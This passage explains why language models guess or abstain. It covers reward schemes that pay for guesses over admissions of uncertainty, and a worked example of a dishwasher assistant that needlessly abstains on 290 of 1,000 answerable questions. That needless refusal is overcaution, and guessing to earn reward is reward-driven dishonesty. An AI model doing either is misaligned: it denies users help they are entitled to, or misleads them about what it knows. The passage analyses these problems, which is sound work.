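Rewards for guessing are the easiest to confuse with a mismatch, because they also affect how much evidence the model needs before it abstains. The EBU study cites *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which argues that training and testing reward guesses over admissions of uncertainty. If a model earns a point for each right answer and nothing for abstaining, it should always answer, even when the share of unanswerable questions is the same in training and real use. Adding more unanswerable questions to training wouldn't help unless the developer also rewarded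 abstaining on them.

Several causes can also operate at once, and their effects don't always add up. In the earlier example where customers' typos made answerable questions harder to recognise, the dishwasher assistant needlessly abstained on 290 of every 1,000 questions. Removing the typos would prevent 143 of those abstentions, and correcting the threshold for the true share would prevent 282. These add up to more than 290 because each remedy alone would prevent many of the same abstentions. The company can therefore measure how much each remedy would help, but it can't assign a fraction of the problem to the mismatch.
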